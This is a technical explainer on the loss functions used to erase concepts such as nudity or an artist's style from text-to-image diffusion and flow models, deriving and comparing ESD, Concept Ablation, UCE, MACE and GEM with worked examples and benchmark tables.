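# Loss functions for concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models

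## What an erasure loss measures

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style. The developer fine-tunes a finished model, such as the openly released Stable Diffusion, by training it briefly with a new loss function. A loss function computes the number that training tries to reduce, so it determines what "stops producing" means in practice. Two developers who both want to erase Van Gogh's style can end up with quite different models because they used different losses.

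Many services filter prompts or finished pictures, which is simpler than changing the model. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) note in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* that users can get around such filters. When the code is openly released, anyone who downloads the model can delete the filter, because it is a separate piece of the program. An edit to the weights (the learned numbers inside the network) is present in every copy of the edited model. Besides fine-tuning, Kim and Qi (2025) describe two other approaches in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*: closed-form methods, which solve for new weights directly, and methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is generating. The choice of loss matters most in fine-tuning.

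The running example is a developer who wants to erase Van Gogh, the target concept, and keep Monet. This pair is deliberately difficult because Kim and Qi warn that removing Van Gogh may alter the images a model produces in the style of other Impressionists, and that this effect gets little attention in the usual evaluations.

### From noise to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that most later work follows. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a time step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draw some Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

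$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ starts near 1 and falls almost to 0, so early steps are nearly clean and the last is nearly pure noise. The network sees $x_t$ and $t$ and has to guess $\epsilon$. Its guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the noise prediction, and the training loss is the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

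To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works back from step 1,000 to step 1. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a scaled part of that prediction and (except at the end) adds a little fresh noise. Training never runs this chain. Each training example covers a single step, and the picture results from many good predictions in a row.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved noising and denoising out of pixel space. An encoder first compresses the image into a much smaller array, the latent $z$. Noising and denoising operate on this latent, and a decoder turns the final result back into pixels in one pass. They also conditioned the model on a prompt. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and cross-attention layers weight those vectors separately at each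 location in the latent. Stable Diffusion typically takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in a shared space. The noise prediction also depends on the prompt $c$, and is written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$.

One more ingredient matters a good deal for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the prompt in a random share of training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. At each sampling step they run it both ways and combine the results (dropping $t$):

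$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big],\quad s = 1+w$$

The bracket is what the prompt adds, and raising $s$ exaggerates it and makes the images less varied. If the predictions were exact, the bracket would be proportional to a gradient, the direction in latent space that most quickly changes the probability of "Van Gogh" given the noisy picture. Ho and Salimans caution that this is only approximate for real networks, and that there may be no classifier whose gradient matches the bracket. Still, a pretrained model provides a rough direction for Van Gogh, which an erasure loss can use without a separate classifier. Guidance also means that if fine-tuning leaves a faint trace of Van Gogh in the prompted prediction, the sampler multiplies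 that trace by $s$ at every step.

Some newer generators, including Flux, use flow matching instead of diffusion. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both with the same notation. In both, the noisy state is a weighted sum of the clean latent and noise, but a diffusion network predicts the noise while a flow-matching network predicts a velocity. A loss that compares predictions therefore has the same form for both.

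### The general objective

A large family of erasure losses fits one template, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write roughly as follows:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(R),\, f_W(R)\big)$$

Here $W$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta$ for the change fine-tuning makes to them. The function $f$ is the model's behaviour on a prompt, left vague for now, and $D$ is a measure of discrepancy. The original model, $f_W$, stays frozen as the reference. The prompt $c$ asks for the target, and $a$ is the anchor, whose output the edited model should give instead. $R$ is everything else.

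The first part is the erasure term. Given "a wheat field by Van Gogh", the edited model should behave as the frozen model does on "a painting of a wheat field". The second part, the preservation term, asks the edited model to treat Monet exactly as the frozen model does, and $\lambda$ sets how much a departure costs. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss does nothing to protect Monet, who survives only if the edit happens to miss him. In practice $R$ is a sample as well, because nobody can list everything that an image model knows. (Not every loss has an anchor. Some just push down a score for the target, and then the first term has nothing to be close to.)

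The choice of anchor affects both how strongly a concept is erased and how much other concepts are damaged. Zhang and colleagues tested ten target concepts with the same erasure algorithm, changing only the kind of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target gave the weakest erasure and did less damage elsewhere. Unrelated anchors far from the target erased more strongly but did the most damage, both to the target's neighbours and to concepts further away. The best compromise, on a trade-off score that Zhang and colleagues devised, came from siblings, which are concepts in the target's category that lack its defining features. For Van Gogh, a sibling might be another painter with a clearly different style.

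They also found that erasure damaged a target's neighbours more than random unrelated concepts, so erasing Van Gogh is likely to affect Monet more than an unrelated concept. In tests on 100 concepts per category, more of the target remained after erasing artist styles and objects than after erasing celebrities. The effect of erasing a style was also spread over more cross-attention layers than the effect of erasing a celebrity, which was concentrated in a few. This is a correlation, but it suggests that Van Gogh's style is one of the harder concepts to erase cleanly.

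### Three places to measure the discrepancy

Erasure losses differ mainly in their choice of $D$ and $f$, which the template leaves open. A developer can compare single noise predictions, whole distributions of outputs, or finished images.

Comparing noise predictions is the cheapest. Give the same noisy latent to both networks, with the target prompt for the edited one and the anchor prompt for the frozen one, and take the squared difference:

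$$\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_W(z_t,a,t)\rVert^2$$

Kim and Qi give this as the generic fine-tuning loss. The comparison takes one pass through each network and one gradient computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced an early method that many later ones build on. It trained for 1,000 gradient steps on one example at a time, which is very little training for an image model.

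Such a loss doesn't measure the finished image. It averages over time steps and over positions in the latent, so it can be low even if the style still gets in at a few steps. Sampling feeds each step's output into the next, so small errors may accumulate or cancel out, and the loss doesn't measure which happens. It also gives a difference in the brushwork the same weight as an equally large difference in the sky.

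A loss can compare the distribution of all the pictures the edited model might generate for "Van Gogh" with the distribution of all those the frozen model might generate for "a painting". A divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probability densities, and *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) starts from the KL divergence between the anchor and target distributions. However, calculating the probability a diffusion model gives to a particular picture takes a lot of compute. One solution is to split the chain into steps, where each KL divergence compares two Gaussians and reduces to a squared error between predictions, which takes much less compute. Another is to draw samples from both models and train a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell them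 apart. This requires extra sampling, and the result depends on how good the discriminator is.

A divergence depends only on how often each image occurs. The edited model can respond to a prompt with a completely different wheat field from the one the original model generated, and the divergence can stay the same as long as the overall distribution of images matches the target. One recognisable Van Gogh in a thousand images may also barely affect a divergence estimated from samples, even though it is exactly what the developer was trying to prevent.

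Finished images are closest to what a person would judge. To score one, the developer runs the whole chain, decodes the result and gives it to another network, which might return the probability that the picture is a Van Gogh or its distance from a reference picture. This takes much more computation than scoring a single prediction. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a prediction is one call to the network, while a picture is the decoded result of a whole chain of calls, and an exact gradient has to be propagated back through all of them. Rombach and colleagues say the older pixel-space models take 25 to 1,000 sequential steps per picture, and about five days on one A100 (a data-centre graphics card) to produce 50,000 pictures, which is nearly nine seconds each before computing any gradient. Latent models need less computation per step, but the steps still have to run in order. One shortcut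 is to rearrange the mixing formula and estimate the clean latent from a single prediction, but the estimate is blurry when $t$ is large.

Here the loss misses any part of the concept that the scoring network doesn't detect. If the network recognises Van Gogh by swirling skies, training can remove the swirls and leave the rest of the style. Wherever the developer measures $D$, the loss covers only the prompts used in training. Adversarial prompts are deliberately chosen from outside that set to bring the concept back.

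### Goals and yardsticks

Researchers judge an edited model on three goals. Erasure means that ordinary requests for the target no longer produce it. Preservation means that clean content, the pictures from prompts that don't ask for the target, stays the same. Robustness means that the target stays away even when someone tries to retrieve it with an adversarial prompt or an adversarial starting image. Xie and colleagues list locality, the effect on concepts close to the target, as a separate aspect, and it needs the most attention when the target is Monet.

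Li and colleagues state the problem as maximising erasure while limiting how much retained concepts may change and how well the worst attack may do. This is stricter than the two-term loss, whose weighted sum lets a large gain in erasure offset severe damage to a retained concept such as Monet's style. Because the second limit applies to the worst attack rather than the average, the model fails if any one of the attacks considered works.

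These are the usual measurements. Several change direction depending on which pictures they describe.

| Yardstick | What it is | Which way is good |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and of its prompt, often multiplied by 100 | Higher on clean prompts, lower on target prompts |
| Accuracy | Share of pictures that CLIP or another classifier assigns to the concept in the prompt | High for Monet, low for Van Gogh |
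| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Distance between two sets of pictures, from the mean and covariance of a recognition network's features | Lower, on clean content |
| KID (Kernel Inception Distance) | A kernel-based comparison of the same kind of features, better suited to small sets | Lower, on clean content |
| LPIPS | Perceptual distance between two pictures, from network features weighted to fit human judgements | Before against after the edit: low for Monet, high for Van Gogh |
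| NudeNet count | Number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector finds in a set of pictures | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts whose output contains the erased concept, according to a stated detector | Lower |

Metric names can mislead. Kim and Qi define "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of pictures in which a classifier still finds the concept, so lower is better. The "erasure rate" of Li and colleagues is one minus that kind of score, which makes higher better.

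Results also depend on the prompts. For nudity and other unsafe content, the standard set is I2P, which has 4,703 prompts from real users, and researchers usually run NudeNet on the resulting pictures. For clean content, they use captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion supply adversarial prompts. The style sets are much smaller. *TRCE* (2025) uses 20 prompts per artist, erasing the style of Van Gogh or the contemporary painter Kelly McKernan and checking that unrelated styles survive. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 50 Van Gogh prompts and scores the pictures by the top prediction of a classifier fine-tuned on WikiArt, a collection of paintings. With one picture per prompt, each picture changes the result by five percentage points in a set of 20 and two in a set of 50, so small differences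 between methods on these sets mean little.

No single metric is enough to judge an erasure loss. In an ablation of S-GRACE, the method that *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* proposes, setting either of two weights in the loss to zero reduced attack success to 0%, but it also lowered the CLIP score to about 16 and raised FID to about 90. One run with both weights on had an attack success rate of 11.97%, a CLIP score of 29.21 and an FID of 15.96. Judged only by attack success, the two models with a zeroed weight would rank above this one, even though they have largely stopped following prompts.

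### A yardstick inside the loss

Several of these measures can also be used in the loss, provided they have a usable gradient and are fast enough to compute thousands of times. A measure used for evaluation can be slower, but training must not have already optimised against it. If a developer fine-tunes a model until a Van Gogh classifier gives every picture a low score, that score shows only that the optimisation worked. Testing whether a person would still see a Van Gogh requires at least a detector that played no part in training.

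Ho and Salimans raised a version of this worry before anyone applied it to erasure. An older technique steered sampling with the gradient of an image classifier, and it improved scores like FID, which are also computed with an image classifier. They asked whether the technique had made the pictures better or had simply acted as an adversarial attack on such classifiers. Their own guidance method achieved a similar trade-off without a classifier, which is some evidence that the gains weren't only an artefact.

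A training loss and a measure of image quality can rank models differently, even when neither model was trained on the quality measure. Ho and colleagues trained the same diffusion model on a standard set of small images, once with the full theoretical likelihood bound and once with a simplified squared error. The full bound gave a slightly better likelihood score, 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, but a much worse FID, 13.51 against 3.17 (lower is better for both).

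## Squared error between noise predictions, 2023

The first widely used erasure losses were based on the same squared error that trains diffusion models. In March 2023, two groups fine-tuned Stable Diffusion using a squared difference between noise predictions. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, pushes the prediction for the target concept away from the original model's prediction, while Concept Ablation, the method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, pulls it towards the prediction for an anchor concept. The losses differ by only one term, but that term affects how much else in the model changes.

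### Steering away from the target

ESD starts from probabilities. Let $P(x)$ be the frozen model's distribution over pictures, and $P(c\mid x)$ the probability that picture $x$ belongs under the label $c$, here "Van Gogh". The new distribution should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Take two pictures that start out equally likely, one with a 90% chance of being a Van Gogh and one with 10%. With $\eta=1$ the first becomes nine times less likely than the second. With $\eta=3$ it becomes 729 times less likely.

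Nobody has trained a classifier $P(c\mid x)$ for this, but Bayes' rule rewrites it as $P(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$, and the generator already holds a version of both distributions over $x$. Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $P(c)$ and the normalising constant drop out because neither depends on the picture:

$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)\big]$$

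A noise prediction estimates such a gradient, multiplied by a negative factor that depends only on the time step. Every term carries that factor, so it cancels, and the formula turns into one about noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}=\epsilon_W(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_W(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_W(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale, $s=-\eta$. The loss is then $\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}\rVert^2$.

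A training step needs the name of the concept but no images. The edited model starts from noise and runs the sampler with the prompt "Van Gogh" down to a random time step. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that partly denoised latent twice, once with the prompt and once without. The developer combines the two predictions into $\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}$ and updates the edited model. The sampler has to run again for every update.

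Training departs from the derivation in two ways. The ratio describes finished pictures, but training applies it at every noise level, and adding noise to $P_{\text{new}}$ doesn't give the ratio of the noised distributions. The formula also describes everything the new model draws, but training enforces it only for the prompt $c$. How far the effect spreads beyond that prompt depends a lot on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text comes in, and mostly affects prompts that mention Van Gogh by name. ESD-u trains everything except those layers, and it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' pictures. The paper recommends ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

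### Moving towards an anchor

Training a model away from a concept doesn't specify what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes an even blunter version as a baseline, which maximises the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target. With longer training, that model drifted towards noisy images and got worse at drawing closely related concepts. Concept Ablation therefore has the user name an anchor concept to draw instead, such as "painting" for Van Gogh or "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat.

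Its starting point is the KL divergence between two whole denoising chains, the frozen model's chain given the anchor $a$ and the edited model's chain given the target $c$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(z_{0:T}\mid a)\,\big\Vert\,p_{W+\Delta}(z_{0:T}\mid c)\big)$$

Each chain begins with the same pure noise and then multiplies one transition probability per step. The noise cancels in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which leaves one KL divergence per step:

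$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim p_W(\cdot\mid a)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,a)\,\big\Vert\,p_{W+\Delta}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\big)$$

Both transitions are Gaussians with the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, and for two such Gaussians the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Each mean is a linear combination of $z_t$ and the predicted noise. Both chains share $z_t$, so it drops out of the difference, and only the predictions are left:

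$$w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_W(z_t,a,t)-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

The weight $w_t$ combines the constants. The paper's main text omits the square on the norm, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. Because the divergence between whole chains is never smaller than the divergence between the final images, a low enough loss would guarantee that "Van Gogh" prompts produce nearly the same distribution of images as prompts for ordinary paintings. ESD's derivation provides no such guarantee. However, the guarantee only covers sampling without guidance, and users sample with guidance.

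The practical version avoids the slow step of drawing $z_t$ from the frozen chain. The developer instead generates 1,000 anchor images once, from 200 prompts, and adds noise to them as in ordinary training. Keeping a frozen copy of the network takes extra memory, so the edited network also makes the anchor prediction. A stop-gradient treats that prediction as a constant, which prevents the update from changing it to match the target prediction. Using one network for both predictions assumes that the anchor prediction barely changes during fine-tuning. An ordinary training loss on the anchor images can help keep it stable, which matters when the target prompt contains the anchor, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat".

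That is the model-based variant. The noise-based one mislabels the data instead. It pairs a picture of an ordinary cat with the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat" and trains on the pair in the usual way, with the actual noise $\epsilon$ as the answer:

$$w_t\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

If the frozen model were perfect, both variants would have the same optimum, since the best possible noise prediction is the average of the noises that could have produced $z_t$. But the noise-based target scatters around that average, which probably explains why training with it is slower. The paper's sample pictures come from 100 training steps for the model-based variant and 200 for the noise-based one, and the model-based variant did as well or better on the target concept and on related concepts. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), which re-ran the method, also found the noise-based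 variant slower and sometimes worse, and dropped it.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so reversing its direction changes the loss. The version above computes the loss only on noisy ordinary paintings. A reversed version, which trains on noisy pictures of the target, did marginally better on styles but worse on specific characters and objects.

### The two losses in two dimensions

A real noise prediction has thousands of entries, but two are enough to compare the losses. Suppose the frozen model predicts $(0.2, 0.1)$ for the empty prompt and $(0.8, 0.1)$ for "Van Gogh" on the same noisy latent, a difference of $(0.6, 0)$. With $\eta=1$, ESD subtracts this difference from the empty-prompt prediction, so its target is $(-0.4, 0.1)$. Suppose also that the prediction for the anchor "painting" is $(0.5, 0.4)$. The edited model starts as a copy of the frozen one, so it initially predicts $(0.8,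 0.1)$ for "Van Gogh".

The last column assumes that training hits its target exactly and that the unconditional prediction doesn't move, and then applies guidance with $s=7.5$.

| Prediction to match | Value | Initial squared error | Guided prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0.8, 0.1) | – | (4.7, 0.1) |
| Anchor | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.18 | (2.45, 2.35) |
| Empty prompt ($\eta=0$) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.36 | (0.2, 0.1) |
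| ESD, $\eta=1$ | (−0.4, 0.1) | 1.44 | (−4.3, 0.1) |
| ESD, $\eta=3$ | (−1.6, 0.1) | 5.76 | (−13.3, 0.1) |

ESD's initial error is 1.44, eight times the anchor's 0.18. Training has to move the prediction 1.2 units rather than about 0.42, and it does so by changing weights that also produce Monet. All else being equal, the larger move disturbs more of what those weights do. ESD's initial error is always $(1+\eta)^2$ times the squared length of what the prompt adds, so raising $\eta$ quickly increases the error and, with it, the disturbance.

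The frozen model already predicts $(0.5, 0.4)$ for some prompt and can continue from there to a decent picture. ESD's target, by contrast, is an extrapolation that may not match the model's prediction for any prompt, and guidance then exaggerates it. However, an anchor this close to Van Gogh may leave some of his style in the model.

The example gives a reason to expect stronger erasure and more side effects from ESD, but it doesn't guarantee either. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so a loss eight times as large doesn't mean steps eight times as large. A small weight change in a direction that the model's imitation of Monet depends on can also do more damage than a large change in another direction. The expectation can be checked against the early experiments.

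### The first results on nudity and styles

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested nudity erasure by generating one picture for each I2P prompt and counting those that NudeNet flagged. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. ESD-u with $\eta=1$ reduced that by 83%, to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered data, produced 417. On COCO captions, ESD-u had an FID of 13.68, slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.4's 14.50.

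Raising $\eta$ had the cost that the formula predicts. The same paper compared nudity removal with how well a classifier could still recognise pictures of ten everyday object classes:

| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The increase from 1 to 10 improved erasure by nine points but lowered accuracy by 27 points on images of objects unrelated to nudity, such as golf balls and churches.

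Thirteen participants judged how well styles had been erased, giving about 170 responses each. They looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a sixth picture was by the same artist. The five subjects were four contemporary artists, including Kelly McKernan, and one manga series. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by a similar artist 3.16, and unedited Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. After ESD-x the imitations averaged 1.12, compared with 2.00 and 2.22 for two techniques that steer the sampler without changing the weights. A score of 1.12 is far below that of a similar artist, so ESD wasn't just substituting a neighbouring style. That fits a loss that pushes away from the target rather than towards a replacement, though thirteen raters is a small panel.

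Erasing whole object classes worked less well. Across ten models, each with one class erased, a classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the other nine. Accuracy on "church" was still 54.2% after erasure, because the edit tended to remove crosses and leave the building.

Concept Ablation tested 16 removals: four characters or objects, four artists (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski) and eight training images that Stable Diffusion had memorised. With the prompts that triggered the memorised images, an average of 60.1% of pictures were near-copies before the edit and 0.3% were afterwards. For characters and styles, CLIP scores on 200 pictures per concept fell for the target and mostly held steady for related concepts. FID on COCO rose slightly, from 16.35 to an average of 16.99. Each removal took around five minutes.

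With Van Gogh ablated, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting because none of the training prompts included that title. The reversed KL did remove some famous paintings, perhaps because it trains on latents that already contain them. Images in Monet's style were also sometimes visibly worse.

### Holding the empty prompt still

The last column of the two-dimensional table is correct only if fine-tuning doesn't change the unconditional prediction, and neither 2023 loss enforces this. The sampler uses that prediction at every step for every prompt, with weight $1-s$, or $-6.5$ at a guidance scale of $s = 7.5$. If fine-tuning shifts the unconditional prediction by 0.1 and doesn't change the prediction for "Monet", the guided prediction for "Monet" shifts by 0.65 in the opposite direction.

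Hong, Lee and Woo (2023), in *All but One*, built their loss around this. They split a prompted prediction into the unconditional part and the guidance term, which is what the prompt adds, and tried to change only the second. In its basic form, and leaving out $t$, the loss is

$$\gamma^2\,\big\lVert[\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z,c)-\mathrm{sg}\,\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z,\varnothing)]-[\epsilon_W(z,a)-\epsilon_W(z,\varnothing)]\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z,\varnothing)-\epsilon_W(z,\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

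with $\gamma=7.5$ and $\lambda=5$ for nudity. The first term matches the target's guidance to the anchor's. Here sg is the stop-gradient again. Without it, training could lower the error by moving the unconditional prediction, which would alter every picture the model makes. The second term penalises any drift that happens anyway through the shared weights.

In the example the anchor's guidance is $(0.3, 0.3)$ and the target's starts at $(0.6, 0)$. Apart from the factor $\gamma^2$ the initial error is 0.18, the same as for the plain anchor loss, so the two losses part ways only once the unconditional prediction begins to move. (For most of their experiments Hong and colleagues changed the first term a little. They kept the target's own guidance and added a correction built from concepts that the user names, using only its largest entries, so that replacing "bubble gun" with "gun" wouldn't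 bring in war as well.)

One experiment compared nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measured how much the edit changed other content by generating 1,000 random objects before and after it from the same random seeds and computing SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

| Model | NudeNet score (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | – |
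| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.45 | 0.657 |
| All but One | 0.33 | 0.762 |

ESD removed nearly all the nudity but rearranged unrelated pictures most, while Concept Ablation left more nudity and rearranged unrelated pictures less, as the example would suggest. These results don't isolate the effect of the losses, because ESD ran for about 1,000 steps and Concept Ablation for 200, and the methods don't all train the same layers. The method All but One beat Concept Ablation on both measures but left far more nudity than ESD. FID hardly differed between the methods (13.19 to 14.27), so a paper that reports only FID can miss a complete change of composition.

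The method is a poor choice for erasing Van Gogh's style, according to the paper that introduced it. In that paper's experiments with painting styles, either most styles were erased together or the penalty was so strong that little changed.

### Squared error on the attention weights

All of these losses need many training steps, because a noise prediction depends on the weights in a complicated way. The output of a single matrix depends on its weights more simply. In a cross-attention layer, one matrix turns each text vector into a key, which determines where in the picture a word has an effect. Another matrix turns it into a value, which is what the word contributes there. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method known as UCE, which applies the squared error directly to these two matrices.

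Write $M_0$ for one of the matrices and $M$ for its replacement. Each target $c$ in the set $E$ has an anchor $a_c$ ("art" for a painter, the empty prompt for nudity), and $R$ holds the concepts to keep. All of them are now text vectors:

$$\min_M\;\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Mc-M_0a_c\rVert^2+\sum_{r\in R}\lVert Mr-M_0r\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary least squares. Set the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero, collect the terms that contain $M$, and solve:

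$$M=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}M_0a_cc^{\top}+\sum_{r\in R}M_0rr^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}cc^{\top}+\sum_{r\in R}rr^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

An edit requires no sampling, time steps or gradient descent, and takes under a minute. The loss has no term for images, so redirecting the words "Van Gogh" relies on the assumption that the images will change accordingly. Because $M$ is linear, the edit also moves any text vector that overlaps with Van Gogh's, unless $R$ keeps it fixed.

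This method worked better than ESD-u on single objects. On the same ten classes, average accuracy fell to 2.6% on the erased class (ESD-u: 12.6%) and stayed at 79.8% on the others (ESD-u: 63.2%), even with nothing in $R$. The model still worked with up to about 100 artists erased at once, when its CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the original model. At 500 artists it had largely stopped working, with a CLIP score of 21.06 and an FID of 72, up from about 15.

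UCE was weak at erasing nudity from the beginning. In its own paper, it cut the I2P nudity count by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u. The original ESD paper had reported 83% for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector, even though the two papers share three authors. Whatever the cause of the discrepancy, percentages from different papers in this field aren't safe to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

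Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, found a weakness in the approach. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the other tokens also carry information about the puppy. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt vector, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore applies the closed-form solution to the surrounding words. For the target "airplane", it maps the keys and values of the other words in the prompt to those they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane".

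For the target word itself, Lu and colleagues use a different loss in MACE. They generate eight pictures of the concept, outline it in each with a segmentation model, and again use a squared penalty, this time to push the attention that the word receives inside the outline towards zero. They train a separate LoRA, a small add-on to the weights, for each concept. A final least-squares fit merges the LoRAs into one matrix, which let MACE erase up to 100 concepts together.

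MACE trains mostly on time steps 200 to 400 out of 1,000, when the image already has a rough outline and the person's identity is forming. Early in sampling, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still turn into any face, and changing the model at that stage might worsen its portraits of every other celebrity called Paul.

### From noise to velocity

The flow-matching models that have replaced the older Stable Diffusion versions predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a latent should move from noise to picture. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes both 2023 losses in terms of velocities. The anchor loss becomes $\lVert v_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c)-v_W(z_t,a)\rVert^2$, and ESD's negatively guided target carries over in the same way.

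The KL argument is harder to apply to flow models because their samplers are usually deterministic, so there are no Gaussians to compare. Grebe and colleagues came to this problem from EraseFlow, a method that raises the probability of an anchor's entire denoising path under the target prompt. They treat each step as if it were a Gaussian centred on $z_t-\Delta_t v$, where $\Delta_t$ is the step size. The log-probability of a step is then a negative squared error between velocities plus a constant, so the loss is again a weighted sum of squares.

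Because this is an approximation, they tested it on the flow model FLUX.1 [dev]. With EraseFlow's original loss, 9.77% of I2P nudity prompts produced an unsafe image, compared with 8.49% for plain squared error. On a second prompt set, the figures were 36.66% and 36.32%. So at least for nudity on this model, the more elaborate objective had little advantage over squared error.

Their own loss combines the pull of Concept Ablation with the push of ESD:

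$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert v_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c)-v_W(z_t,a)\rVert-\eta\,\lVert v_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c)-v_W(z_t,c)\rVert\big)$$

The first distance is to the anchor and the second is to the model's old behaviour on the target. If the two-dimensional example is read as velocities and $\eta=1$, GEM's value for nudity, the edited model starts at $(0.8,0.1)$ with a loss of about 0.42. The loss reaches zero at $(0.65, 0.25)$, halfway to the anchor, where the two distances are equal. So at a single latent, GEM requires less movement than either of the 2023 losses. It compensates by covering the first ten steps of a sampling path together in each update, and by using a learning rate a hundred times the one ESD used on Stable Diffusion.

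MACE avoids those first ten steps because Lu and colleagues wanted to protect similar concepts by leaving early sampling unchanged. GEM trains on those steps and still kept other celebrities largely intact. However, the models are different, and Grebe and colleagues themselves list where to apply the guidance as an open question.

### The same losses as baselines in 2026

*GEM* also contains the most direct recent comparison, in which each method erased nudity from FLUX. The first two columns give the percentage of pictures that NudeNet flagged as unsafe, on 931 nudity-related I2P prompts and on 100 pictures from explicit requests such as "a photo of a naked person". FID measures how much the edited model's pictures for 10,000 COCO captions differ from the unedited model's.

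| Method | I2P | Blunt requests | FID | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX | 20.20 | 77 | 0 | – |
| ESD | 17.62 | 56 | 4.12 | 32:26 |
| UCE | 18.69 | 73 | 2.47 | 0:12 |
| Concept Ablation | 12.43 | 53 | 8.12 | 35:14 |
| GEM | 6.77 | 10 | 8.20 | 3:27 |

ESD's reduction on I2P is about 13%, compared with the 83% its first paper reported on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Grebe and colleagues credit UCE with suppressing explicit content in 27 of the 100 blunt requests, but the unedited model already produced no explicit content for 23 of them, so the edit accounts for four.

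The order has changed too. On Stable Diffusion, ESD erased much more nudity than Concept Ablation and disturbed more. On FLUX, Concept Ablation erases more and disturbs more. Whatever the two-dimensional example says about the losses alone, the model and the training settings can evidently reverse it. (These are also ports of old methods to a new architecture, run by the authors of a competitor, and a better-tuned ESD might do better.)

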